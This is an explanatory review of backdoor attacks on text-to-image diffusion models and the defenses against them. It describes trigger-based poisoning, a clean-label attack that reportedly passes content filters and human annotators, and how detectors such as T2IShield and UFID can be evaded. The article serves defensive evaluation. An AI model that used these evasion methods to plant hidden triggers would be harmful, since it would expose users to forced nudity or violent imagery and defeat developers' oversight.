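# Whether backdoored text-to-image models evade defenses and commercial content filters

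## How a text-to-image model is backdoored, and where a defender can look

A text-to-image model is a machine learning system that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Most research on tampering with such models uses Stable Diffusion, which its developers released to the public in 2022. Training a text-to-image model from scratch takes enormous datasets and a lot of computing power, so most people download one that is already trained, and they may then train it further on their own images (fine-tuning). According to *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tens of millions of people share or download such models on open platforms.

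This reliance on other people's models and data lets an attacker plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a character, a phrase, a sentence form or a meaning. When it is present, the model draws what the attacker chose instead of what the user asked for. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) started this line of research with *Rickrolling the Artist*. Their trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same on a screen as the Latin letter. When a prompt about boats on a lake contained it, the model returned pictures of the singer Rick Astley. They warned that the same mechanism could force pornographic or violent images on a user, or images biased against an identity group.

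A backdoor differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a prompt to get a forbidden picture out of an unaltered model. A backdoor's trigger must work, and the model must otherwise stay as good as it was, since a model that draws badly attracts suspicion or finds no users. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reran nine attacks under the same conditions, measures these two requirements separately, as specificity and utility.

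### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To train the model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to captioned images, and the model learns to predict the noise in each image, using the caption as a guide.

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder, a neural network, then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context.

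The denoiser, a network of a type known as a U-Net, receives three things: a noisy image, the number of the current step and the embeddings. The noisy image is in a compressed form, the latent, which saves computation. The denoiser predicts the noise, a sampling rule subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, often for 50 steps. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and it exaggerates the difference between them:

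noise used = noise(no prompt) + s × [noise(prompt) − noise(no prompt)]

The factor s, the guidance scale, sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture.

The text enters the denoiser through cross-attention. The network computes a query Q from each region of the image, and a key K and a value V from each token. It compares queries with keys and turns the result into weights:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

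Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax converts the raw scores for each region into positive weights that add up to 1. The product M·V is the information that flows from the text into the image. The part of M that belongs to a single token, laid out over the picture, is that token's cross-attention map. It shows how strongly the token influences each region of the image being generated. In a model without a backdoor, the map for "boat" is bright roughly where the boat will be. The denoiser produces these maps at every step, so Wang and colleagues average them over all 50 steps before examining them.

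After the last denoising step, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer, but they still encode the text, denoise repeatedly and decode the result into an image.

Stable Diffusion borrows its text encoder from CLIP, a system whose developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own caption receive similar embeddings. CLIP therefore also serves as a measuring instrument. One feeds it an image and a caption, obtains two vectors A and B, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

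CLIP similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The value can range from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a better match. Even good pairs usually score well below 1, so people compare scores with one another or choose a cutoff from experience. The value measures only how well the caption describes the image, so a violent photograph with an accurate caption scores high. A picture with a small alteration that its caption does not mention may also score high if the main subject matches.

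### Two attackers with different access

An attacker who supplies training data controls only some of the image-caption pairs, not the training itself, and cannot correct the model afterwards if it fails to learn the backdoor. Developers gather huge numbers of pairs from sources they have hardly audited, and the attacker places poisoned samples among them. The image and caption visibly mismatch in dirty-label poisoning but appear to match in clean-label poisoning. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, claims the first clean-label attack on text-to-image models.

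An attacker who distributes a finished model has far more freedom. Struppek and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a clean model, alters it and spreads it through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) considers both a customer who outsources training to a dishonest company and a released model that others fine-tune. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai et al., 2025) also starts from a released model, noting that open models spare users the cost of training and that an attacker can pass off a backdoored one as clean.

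A paper's title is a poor guide to the attacker it assumes. Zhai and colleagues call their attack data poisoning, but their attacker controls the whole training process, so their results do not show what someone could achieve just by uploading a few hundred pictures to the web. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes BiBadDiff, an attack that poisons only a small part of the dataset and aims to put a patch in the corner of the image. The patch appeared for 34.1% of triggered prompts, against 99.6% for the patch attack by Zhai and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the BiBadDiff model had also become bad at ordinary prompts, and its images showed only 19.5% of the requested details, against 84.5%. Lin and colleagues suspect that BiBadDiff, which was originally tested on short template captions, does not work well with fuller descriptions. Poisoning the data alone seems harder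 than backdooring a model with full control of training, at least with the methods of that time.

### Early attacks

The attacks in the table date from 2022 to 2024, and later attack and defense papers still use several of them as standard baselines.

| Attack | Year | Component altered | Output aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 2022 | Text encoder | An image of a hidden description, or an added attribute such as a style |
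| BadT2I | 2023 | Denoiser | A patch in the image, one object in place of another, or a style |
| BAGM | 2023 | Tokenizer, text encoder or image generator | Brand content blended into the picture |
| VillanDiffusion | 2023 | Denoiser, through an add-on module | One fixed image |
| EvilEdit | 2024 | Cross-attention layers of the denoiser | One object in place of another |

Zhai and colleagues developed the BadT2I attack, and Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) developed BAGM. *BAGM* gives the example of a fast-food company that pays for its branding to appear whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". The entries for VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit follow the descriptions by Wang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues.

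The component the attacker altered determines where a trace can first appear. If the backdoor is in the text encoder, the embeddings are corrupted before denoising begins, and inspecting the denoiser's weights will reveal nothing. If it is in the denoiser, the text encoder is clean and the first trace appears in cross-attention or later. The trace also depends on the attacker's intended output. Lin and colleagues found that VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image, made the cross-attention maps of different words look alike, an anomaly that is easy to spot. The maps remained distinct under EvilEdit, which swaps a single object.

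### Four places to look

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by whether they act on training, on the finished model or on its input. A defender can also check the output, but few defenders have access to all four stages.

Before training, a developer can run a data filter, a check that removes suspicious image-caption pairs. The filter can test whether each image matches its caption or whether the image itself shows something prohibited. CLIP similarity is the obvious tool for the first test. At this stage, the developer cannot yet see how the pairs will affect the model. Only the party that trains the model has the data, so a person who downloads a finished model cannot filter the data, and an attacker who trains the model will not filter it honestly.

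Anyone who has the model file can inspect the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior. A defender who also has a trusted copy of the original model can compare the two sets of weights, although legitimate fine-tuning changes weights too. A defender without that copy must search for a trigger that could be any token or combination of tokens, and Wang and colleagues consider testing tokens one at a time infeasible. A defender can also attempt a repair without being sure that a backdoor exists, by removing or editing parts of the network, but Li, Li and colleagues caution that this can lower the quality of ordinary images. Customers of a hosted service never receive the file, so they have to trust the operator.

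Once the model is in use, a prompt-time detector decides whether a prompt contains a trigger. Checking the text alone would catch a stray Cyrillic letter but miss a trigger that is a natural sentence. Most detectors therefore also examine activity inside the model, such as its cross-attention maps, its neuron activations, or how the latent changes from one step to the next. This requires white-box access, the ability to read the values inside the network, which an operator has and an ordinary customer does not. Black-box detectors use only the model's outputs. They change the prompt slightly, generate an image for each version and check whether the images stay more alike than they should, which requires several generations for a single request. Prompt-time detection has the advantage that the trigger must be in the prompt when the check runs, but it cannot warn about a backdoor that nobody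 has used yet.

The finished image is the only thing that everyone can inspect. A content filter is a classifier that flags images showing prohibited content such as nudity or violence. It needs neither the model's weights nor the prompt, and it has no information about how the image was produced. If a trigger turns a dog into a cat or puts a coffee company's logo on a cup, the backdoor has worked, but the image contains nothing prohibited for the filter to flag. If a trigger produces pornography, the filter may block the image without anyone learning that the model is backdoored.

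### Counting successes and false alarms

The literature commonly reports the attack success rate (ASR) for attacks, and the detection rate and false positive rate for defenses.

ASR = triggered prompts that yield the attacker's intended image / all triggered prompts

Detection rate = poisoned or triggered items that the defense flags / all poisoned or triggered items

False positive rate = harmless items that the defense flags / all harmless items

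The items are image-caption pairs for a data filter and prompts for a prompt-time detector. The counts below are invented for illustration. The defender tries 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, attacker's image appears | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Triggered, attacker's image does not appear | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

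The ASR is 900/1,000, or 90%. The detector flags 870 + 80 = 950 of the 1,000 triggered prompts, a detection rate of 95%, and 30 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3%. Five percent of the triggered prompts escape detection, but only 3% both escape and produce the attacker's image. A victim would care about this last figure, which the ASR and detection rate alone do not determine.

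Papers often reduce these results to summary scores. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here (950 + 970)/2,000 = 96%, and it depends on the mix of triggered and harmless prompts in the test. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged prompts that are actually triggered. The area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

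AUC is popular because it does not depend on a threshold. A working detector needs one, since it computes a suspicion score and has to draw the line somewhere. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, set theirs from harmless prompts only. They fit a normal curve to the scores of those prompts and flag whatever lies above

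threshold = μ + mσ

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and m a number that the defender picks. If the scores really follow a normal curve, m = 2 flags about 2.3% of harmless prompts and m = 3 about 0.1%. A higher m also lets more triggered prompts through. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for one of their methods differently, by looking at the scores of 3,000 harmless prompts and of 3,000 prompts with triggers from two known attacks. A defender facing an unknown attack has no triggered prompts to look at.

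The ASR also has a weakness, because it depends on the person or model that judges whether an image shows what the attacker wanted. Lin and colleagues compared two judges on a task in which the trigger should turn a dog into a cat. They used an image classifier with a fixed list of labels and GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures. For Rickrolling the judges nearly agreed, at 95.4% and 96.8%. For EvilEdit the classifier counted 37.1% and GPT-4o 61.1%, and for BadT2I 24.8% and 40.3%. Lin and colleagues trust GPT-4o more because the classifier's labels often do not fit the target. The 24-point gap for EvilEdit is a reason to be careful with any ASR whose judge is unknown.

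An attack with a high ASR can still be easy to notice. A user who requests a dog on a beach and gets a cat with no beach is likely to realize something is wrong. Rickrolling kept only 5.5% of the other details from the prompt, while EvilEdit kept 85.3%. CLIP similarity to the full target caption therefore favored EvilEdit, even though both judges had put Rickrolling far ahead.

### Near-perfect results on both sides

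*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 97.5%, with more than 98% of triggered prompts passing three detection methods. The same four researchers had published T2IShield the year before, and their own detectors were among those the attack evaded. The clean-label paper from CVPR 2026 claims that its attack also evades commercial content filters.

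Some defenders report equally good results. Pan et al. (2026), in *STEDiff*, report a detection rate of up to 99.8%. Li, Liu and colleagues report 96.8% to 99% accuracy against five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and 91.2% against the one attack they report on the newer v3.5. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports lower averages of 87.67% for AUC and 79.49% for F1 across five attack scenarios.

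These claims can all be true, because researchers have mostly not tested these attacks and defenses against each other. Li, Liu and colleagues tested five attacks, but not the one by Zhang and colleagues, who could only test detectors that existed by early 2025. Li, Li and colleagues did test several detectors against the newer attack, and found that existing detectors performed substantially worse when the trigger was a natural-looking sentence instead of an odd character or word.

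## The case that well-made poison passes inspection

A developer can detect dirty-label poisoning with filters. For example, an attacker who wants a model to draw pornography adds pornographic pictures to the training data with harmless captions, such as one about a dog and a car. A content filter will flag the pictures, and a filter that compares pictures with captions will flag the mismatch.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a clean-label paper from CVPR 2026, makes the strongest case that an attacker can get past both defenses and filters. Its abstract claims that the attack succeeds often, leaves the model useful and evades "mainstream defenses, including commercial content filters". The attacker changes each image too slightly for a viewer to notice and rewords its caption into an ordinary sentence that still describes the picture.

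The abstract gives no figures, so the ones that follow come from a summary on the website Paper Notes and are unconfirmed. The summary's averages match the results it lists for each scenario, but one of its comparisons seems to mix two sets of numbers.

### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 3,300 clean image-caption pairs from LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They mixed in 50 poisoned pairs and 300 harmless ones, all supplied by the attacker. The poisoned pairs were made from MSCOCO, a research dataset with human-written captions. The attacker does not control the model or the training. The trigger combines a word choice with a sentence form, and the backdoor should activate only when a prompt contains both.

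The experiment covered three targets. The figures are percentages.

| Requested subject → attacker's image | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, "ASR-N" | False trigger rate | UCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman → nude woman | 99.4 | 91.2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Tableware → handgun | 99.1 | 87.6 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Person → skeleton | 93.1 | 92.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Average | 97.2 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0 |

A human-judged success rate of 97.2% is remarkably high for an attacker who supplies only data. BiBadDiff, the data-poisoning attack in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, had a success rate of 34.1%. The two tests used different targets, data and judges, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much such attacks have improved. The summary also omits the number of triggered prompts behind each percentage, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

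The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time with only 30 poisoned pairs, and more than 99% of the time with 50. A data filter would therefore have to remove about 20 of the 50 pairs even to lower the success rate to 87.5%. Catching a few would not protect the model, although it might alert the developer.

The false trigger rate is the share of prompts containing only part of the trigger that still set off the backdoor. A high rate would expose the backdoor because ordinary users would set it off by accident. In the handgun scenario the rate was 7.9%, and a user who asks for a table setting and gets a gun is likely to complain. But the rates were lower in the other two scenarios, and prompts with even part of the trigger may be uncommon in practice.

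The summary lists some limits. The researchers tested only Stable Diffusion v1.5, an old model by 2026, so the result may not carry over to newer ones. All three targets replace the entire picture with a single concept, and the researchers did not test smaller edits, such as changing one object in an otherwise faithful scene. As with Rickrolling, a user would easily notice such a replacement, even if nobody noticed the poisoned data.

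### What a UCR of zero means

The unsafe content rate (UCR) is the share of poisoned training images that a content filter flags. A UCR of 0 therefore does not show that the filter would pass the images the model generates.

In the nudity scenario, the filter examines a training photograph of a clothed woman with invisible changes and correctly finds no nudity. The harm lies in what the model learns from the photograph. When someone later enters a prompt containing the trigger, the model draws a nude woman. A service that checks its outputs may well block that picture, since nudity filters are designed to detect such content.

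The two dirty-label attacks in the comparison, by Wu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, both had a UCR of 100%. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) confirms that Huang and colleagues used mismatched pairs. If the mismatched picture is a nude, any working nudity filter should flag it. The contrast with the clean-label attack's 0% shows that a clean-label attacker does not have to place prohibited pictures in the data, which removes the main obstacle to the attack when a developer relies on a content filter alone.

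UCR is a poor measure of how well poison hides in general. If a dirty-label attacker added cat pictures with dog captions, the UCR would be 0, even though anyone who compared the pictures with their captions would quickly notice the attack. Many filters aren't designed to flag skeletons, so even a skeleton picture that obviously doesn't match its caption might pass. The comparison with dirty-label attacks covers only the nudity scenario, which had the most content for the filter to flag.

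### Which filters, and how strict

The abstract refers to "commercial content filters" and the summary to mainstream filters for "NSFW" images (not safe for work, usually sexual or violent), but neither names a filter. It is therefore unclear which products and versions the researchers used, and whether the UCR figures come from a commercial filter.

The threshold is also missing. Content filters, like prompt-time detectors, typically compute a score and flag anything above a threshold, so a UCR of 0 at a lenient threshold would be little evidence of the UCR at a strict one.

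The scores themselves would be more informative than the UCR, because a UCR of 0 doesn't show whether the alterations raised the scores. If the altered photographs scored the same as the originals, no threshold could separate them, and the claim of evasion would be very strong. If the alterations raised the scores but left them under the threshold, a developer could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

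### Who counted the successes

The summary doesn't define "ASR-N". It is probably the rate scored by an automatic judge, since the table lists it beside the rate judged by people who looked at the pictures, but this is a guess.

If the guess is right, the column counts against the idea that the attack defeats automatic image checks in general. The same kind of tool that found nothing in the training images would have recognized the attacker's image for 91.2% of triggered prompts in the nudity scenario, 87.6% in the handgun scenario and 92.4% in the skeleton scenario.

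How far this applies to real content filters depends on what judged the images. It cannot have been a nudity detector in all three scenarios, because that would not detect a handgun or a skeleton. The researchers may have used a different detector for each target, or one general model such as GPT-4o, as Lin and colleagues did. A general model may recognize a skeleton without treating it as prohibited.

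The other evaluator, which may have been a machine, also missed some images. The human rate is 8.2 percentage points higher in the nudity scenario and 11.5 points higher in the handgun scenario, though the two rates differ by only 0.7 points for skeletons. An output filter with the same accuracy would let some of the attacker's images through.

### Whether people and text checks notice

A content filter checks only the image, so the researchers also tested whether the poisoned images appeared to match their text. They mixed 50 poisoned image-text pairs with 150 clean ones and gave them to three human annotators, all of whom marked every poisoned pair as consistent.

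This is good evidence that the captions match the pictures, but weaker evidence that nobody could spot the tampering. The annotators seem to have judged whether image and caption agreed, which is an easier test to pass than a search for signs of manipulation. The summary also does not give their verdicts on the clean pairs. An annotator who marked every pair as consistent would have produced the same result, and including a few deliberately mismatched pairs would have ruled that out.

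Fifty pairs are also a small sample. Suppose that a reviewer has a fixed chance p of flagging any one poisoned pair. The chance of flagging none of 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Zero flags in 50 pairs is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 5.8%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The three annotators judged the same 50 pairs, so their verdicts are not independent and should not be counted as 150 separate observations, which would lower the bound to about 2.0%. For the content filter, zero flags among 50 images gives the same 5.8% bound, or 2.0% if each scenario had its own 50 images, for a total of 150.

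At a detection rate of 5.8%, a developer who reviewed all 50 poisoned pairs by hand would remove about three, too few to stop the attack even with such a small sample. But the developer would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one pair, and a single odd picture might be enough to start an investigation.

The researchers also used perplexity to measure how natural the captions were. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, and perplexity is high when the model gives the actual words low probability. Clean captions had a perplexity of 153 and poisoned ones averaged 145, so the poisoned captions looked slightly more natural. Perplexity was 121 in the nudity scenario and 131 in the skeleton scenario, but 182 in the handgun scenario. A perplexity check strict enough to catch the handgun captions would probably flag many clean captions too, though this depends on how widely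 perplexity varies among clean captions.

The summary reports an average CLIP "semantic consistency" of 65% between image and caption. This figure is probably on a different scale from raw CLIP similarity, which is usually around 0.3 for a well-matched pair, and the summary gives no figure for clean pairs. A filter based on CLIP similarity removes pairs that score lower than most, so without the clean scores one cannot tell whether it would remove the poisoned pairs.

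### How much of the data the attacker supplies

Fifty poisoned pairs sounds like a tiny contamination. The fine-tuning set contained 3,300 clean pairs, 50 poisoned ones and the attacker's 300 harmless ones, or 3,650 in total:

poisoned pairs alone: 50 / 3,650 ≈ 1.4%

everything the attacker supplies: (50 + 300) / 3,650 ≈ 9.6%

The higher figure better reflects the access the attack requires, because the harmless pairs teach the model to ignore prompts that contain only part of the trigger. Without these pairs, more than 80% of such prompts produced the attacker's image, and a backdoor that activates so easily would soon be discovered.

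A filter could not detect the attack by inspecting the 300 harmless pairs, because their images are unaltered and their captions fit. The attacker's difficulty is getting them into the dataset. Someone who fine-tunes on a few thousand pictures from a public collection might accept a tenth of them from one contributor without question. A developer who records where the data came from could see that one source supplied 350 pairs and remove them all without knowing which were poisoned.

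The experiment also doesn't show whether poisoning a larger dataset would take the same number of poisoned pairs or the same share. In a dataset of a million pairs, the same number would be 350 pairs, or 0.035%, while the same share, 9.6%, would be about 96,000 pairs. The model also trained on the small dataset 50 times, so it had many chances to learn from each poisoned pair. The result applies most directly to people who fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand pictures, and it is much weaker evidence about models trained from scratch on web-scale data.

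The poisoned pairs also came from a different dataset (MSCOCO) than the clean ones (LAION). MSCOCO captions are plain sentences that describe a scene, whereas LAION captions are whatever text accompanied the picture on the web, often a title or product name. This difference might have helped the model learn the trigger, and it might also help a filter that groups captions by style find the poisoned pairs. An experiment with poisoned and clean pairs from the same source would show how much the result depends on the choice of dataset.

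### The comparison with older attacks

The summary compares the clean-label attack with the two dirty-label baselines on the nudity scenario, but its row for the clean-label attack is identical to that attack's average over all three scenarios. The table below adds the attack's figures for nudity alone, in percent.

| Attack | Success rate, human judges | "ASR-N" | False trigger rate | UCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
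| Wu and colleagues, dirty-label | 97.8 | 96.2 | 19.5 | 100 |
| Huang and colleagues, dirty-label | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Clean-label, figures in the comparison | 97.2 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Clean-label, nudity scenario only | 99.4 | 91.2 | 2.7 | 0 |

If the baseline figures are for nudity alone, the comparison understates how well the clean-label attack performs. For nudity, its human-judged success rate is higher than that of Wu and colleagues' attack, and its false trigger rate is nearly as low as that of Huang and colleagues' attack, though it remains behind both on ASR-N. The baseline figures could instead be averages under the wrong heading, in which case the original comparison stands. Under either reading, the clean-label attack loses at most a few points of human-judged success by using training images that contain nothing prohibited.

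### Whether it is the first of its kind

The abstract calls this the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models, though several earlier works come close. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) poisoned training data with natural-looking images that contained logos, and the trained model then added the logos to its own pictures. The experiments covered 8 logos unknown to the model and 6 from the real world. The attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Nightshade, which makes a model generate a concept incorrectly to protect artists' copyright, also uses matching image-text pairs without planting a hidden trigger.

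SilentBadDiffusion, a 2024 attack that makes a text-to-image model reproduce copyrighted pictures, is a more serious challenge to the claim because it has a trigger and its poisoned captions describe their images. The claim holds only under a narrower definition of clean-label, such as one that requires the attacker to start from ordinary photographs and change them imperceptibly.

Some of the techniques are not new either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already used sentence structure as a trigger in *Trigger without Trace*, apparently an earlier version of their paper on invisible attacks. Outside image generation, *CBV* presents a clean-label backdoor for vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. The CVPR paper's contribution seems to be combining matching pairs, a trigger in ordinary language and target images that a content filter would normally catch.

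### What stopped the attack

One countermeasure in the summary did work. Adding Gaussian noise, which is random variation in the pixels, at a strength of 0.03 or more cut the attack's human-judged success rate almost to zero, because the noise masked the faint alterations to the poisoned images. It also made the images grainy and damaged their structure, so the defense is impractical, according to the summary.

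That verdict may be too quick. The summary does not give the unit of the 0.03. If it is a standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it amounts to about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is visible but fairly light grain. A model trained on thousands of grainy pictures will probably learn to draw grain, which is a real drawback. But a developer could add the noise and then remove it with a denoising program before training, and the summary includes no test of that or any other gentler treatment. The summary does describe the weakness to noise as a possible starting point for a defense.

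The text also has a weak point, because the attack always uses the same sentence form. That form has to be rare, or the backdoor would activate by accident. The summary suggests that a developer might weaken the attack by rewriting captions into a standard form or by looking for rare forms that recur. A perplexity check cannot find recurring forms, because it scores each caption separately and each one reads naturally.

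*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* also proposes altering the wording of prompts while the model is in use. This defense seems well suited to a trigger that requires both a particular word and a particular sentence form, since removing either should leave the backdoor inactive. The summary lists no test of this defense, or of any detector that examines activity inside the model, against the clean-label attack.

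## The case that backdoors leave detectable traces

Even if poisoned samples pass every check before training, the backdoor still has to activate when someone enters the trigger, and a prompt-time detector can look for signs of that. The detector needs no training data and no knowledge of how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The defenders' case rests largely on three detectors. T2IShield (2024) examines cross-attention maps, UFID (2025) compares finished images, and NaviT2I (2025) measures activity in the network during the first denoising step.

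### T2IShield: attention maps that look alike

With an ordinary prompt, each word's cross-attention map has its own shape. Wang and colleagues found that on models backdoored with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, the maps of all the words in a triggered prompt took on much the same structure. They call this the assimilation phenomenon, and their explanation is that a trigger has to suppress the other words to force a particular picture.

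T2IShield includes two tests for this. The first reduces the differences between the maps to a single number. Once the model has generated the image, the detector computes the mean of all the tokens' averaged maps and measures how far each one lies from that mean:

F = (1/L) × Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, and M̄ is the mean map. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all the maps were identical, F would be 0. T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5, the threshold that gave the best average F1 score across the two attacks.

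The second test keeps more of the information in the maps. It turns each map into a list of numbers and shortens the list to 20 values with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then computes a covariance matrix:

C = 1/(L − 1) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

where sᵢ is the shortened map of token i and s̄ is the mean of the shortened maps. The matrix records which features of the maps vary together from one word to the next. After taking the matrix's logarithm, which makes it suitable for simple linear methods, the detector passes it to a classifier that has learned to separate harmless prompts from triggered ones. Like the norm test's threshold, the classifier therefore depends on examples of triggered prompts.

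Both tests require white-box access. Wang and colleagues evaluated them on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They set up the detectors with eight triggers, then tested them on 3,000 harmless prompts and 3,000 triggered prompts, which used eight other triggers and other target images. The setup and the test used the same two attacks.

| Attack | Test | Detection rate (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | Implied false positive rate (%) |
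|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Norm | 97.8 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 8 |
| Rickrolling | Covariance | 85.8 | 96.6 | 90.8 | 3 |
| VillanDiffusion | Norm | 95.8 | 66.1 | 78.0 | 49 |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 95.0 | 80.2 | 86.9 | 23 |

Wang and colleagues report no false positive rates. The last column assumes equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts for each attack, in which case

false positive rate = detection rate × (1/precision − 1)

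By this estimate, the norm test flagged about half of all harmless prompts on the VillanDiffusion models, far too many for an operator to block. The same threshold flagged only 8% on the Rickrolling models. This may be because VillanDiffusion alters the denoiser, which could change the maps of harmless prompts too, while Rickrolling does not. If so, a defender who tunes the threshold on one model can't assume the same false positive rate on another.

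Wang and colleagues also set up each test using one attack and tried it on the other. The covariance test detected 83.8% of VillanDiffusion prompts and 67.6% of Rickrolling prompts, while the norm test detected 71.0% and 98.3%, respectively. These rates are respectable for an unfamiliar attack, but the two attacks are not very different, since both replace the whole picture.

T2IShield can search a flagged prompt for the trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half, and keeps a half whose image still resembles the original. It repeats this until a single token remains, but if neither half produces a similar image, it treats the flag as a false alarm. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts, the search reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, which Wang and colleagues consider too slow for routine use. They intend it only for prompts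 that a faster test has flagged, but a test that flags half of the harmless prompts would still require many searches.

Wang and colleagues did not test T2IShield against an adaptive attack.

### UFID: images that stay too similar

A company that resells access to someone else's model can't read its attention maps. *UFID*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Guan, Hu and colleagues, presents a black-box detector designed for this situation.

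UFID appends one random phrase at a time to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates an image with each. The added words should noticeably change the image for a harmless prompt, but if a trigger controls the output, the model should keep drawing the attacker's picture. UFID embeds the images with an image encoder, normally CLIP's, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It flags the prompt if the images are too similar overall.

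Four images make six pairs. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Pair of images | Harmless prompt | Trigger forces a fixed picture | Trigger turns a dog into a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
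| Average | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.75, UFID would flag the fixed picture and pass the harmless prompt. It would also pass the prompt that turns a dog into a cat, because the rest of the scene still changes with the added phrases, as it would in a clean model.

The published score, which Guan and colleagues call graph density, differs from this average by a constant factor:

score = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (M(M − 1))

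where M is the number of images. The formula counts each pair once but divides by twice the number of pairs, so the score is half the average, or 0.275, 0.465 and 0.285 in the example. This doesn't affect the ranking of prompts, but the threshold has to be on the same scale.

The defender sets the threshold using a few harmless prompts, 20 by default, according to the appendix of the extended version of *UFID* (2024). The defender generates an image for each, computes each image's average similarity to the others, and uses the highest average as the threshold. This requires no triggered prompts, which is a clear advantage over T2IShield. But the 20 prompts are unrelated, whereas the variations of a user's prompt share most of their words. Images from harmless variations may therefore be more alike than the threshold allows, which could cause false alarms.

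Guan and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion v1.4 models fine-tuned on captioned faces or on Pokémon pictures. One attack, by Huang and colleagues, uses personalization, which teaches a model a new concept from a handful of images. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for faces first, then for Pokémon. The false positive rates are again estimates that assume equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts.

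| Attack | Detection rate | Precision | AUC | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 95 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 96 / 94 | 8 / 9 |
| Rickrolling, hidden description | 84 / 85 | 87 / 83 | 90 / 91 | 13 / 17 |
| Rickrolling, added style | 81 / 81 | 82 / 80 | 87 / 87 | 18 / 20 |
| Personalization, one object | 72 / 77 | 76 / 73 | 82 / 81 | 23 / 28 |

UFID works best when the target is a single fixed image and worst when the trigger changes one object. On the Pokémon models, its AUC also depended on the encoder, ranging from 89% to 97% with CLIP encoders but only from 64% to 68% with encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs.

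Guan and colleagues support the method with a proof that disturbed clean images vary more than disturbed triggered ones. The proof concerns models that take noise, not text, as input, and it treats their outputs as normally distributed. It also assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones by a certain margin. A defender facing an unknown attack would want to know whether that assumption holds, so the proof offers little reassurance about attacks with varied targets.

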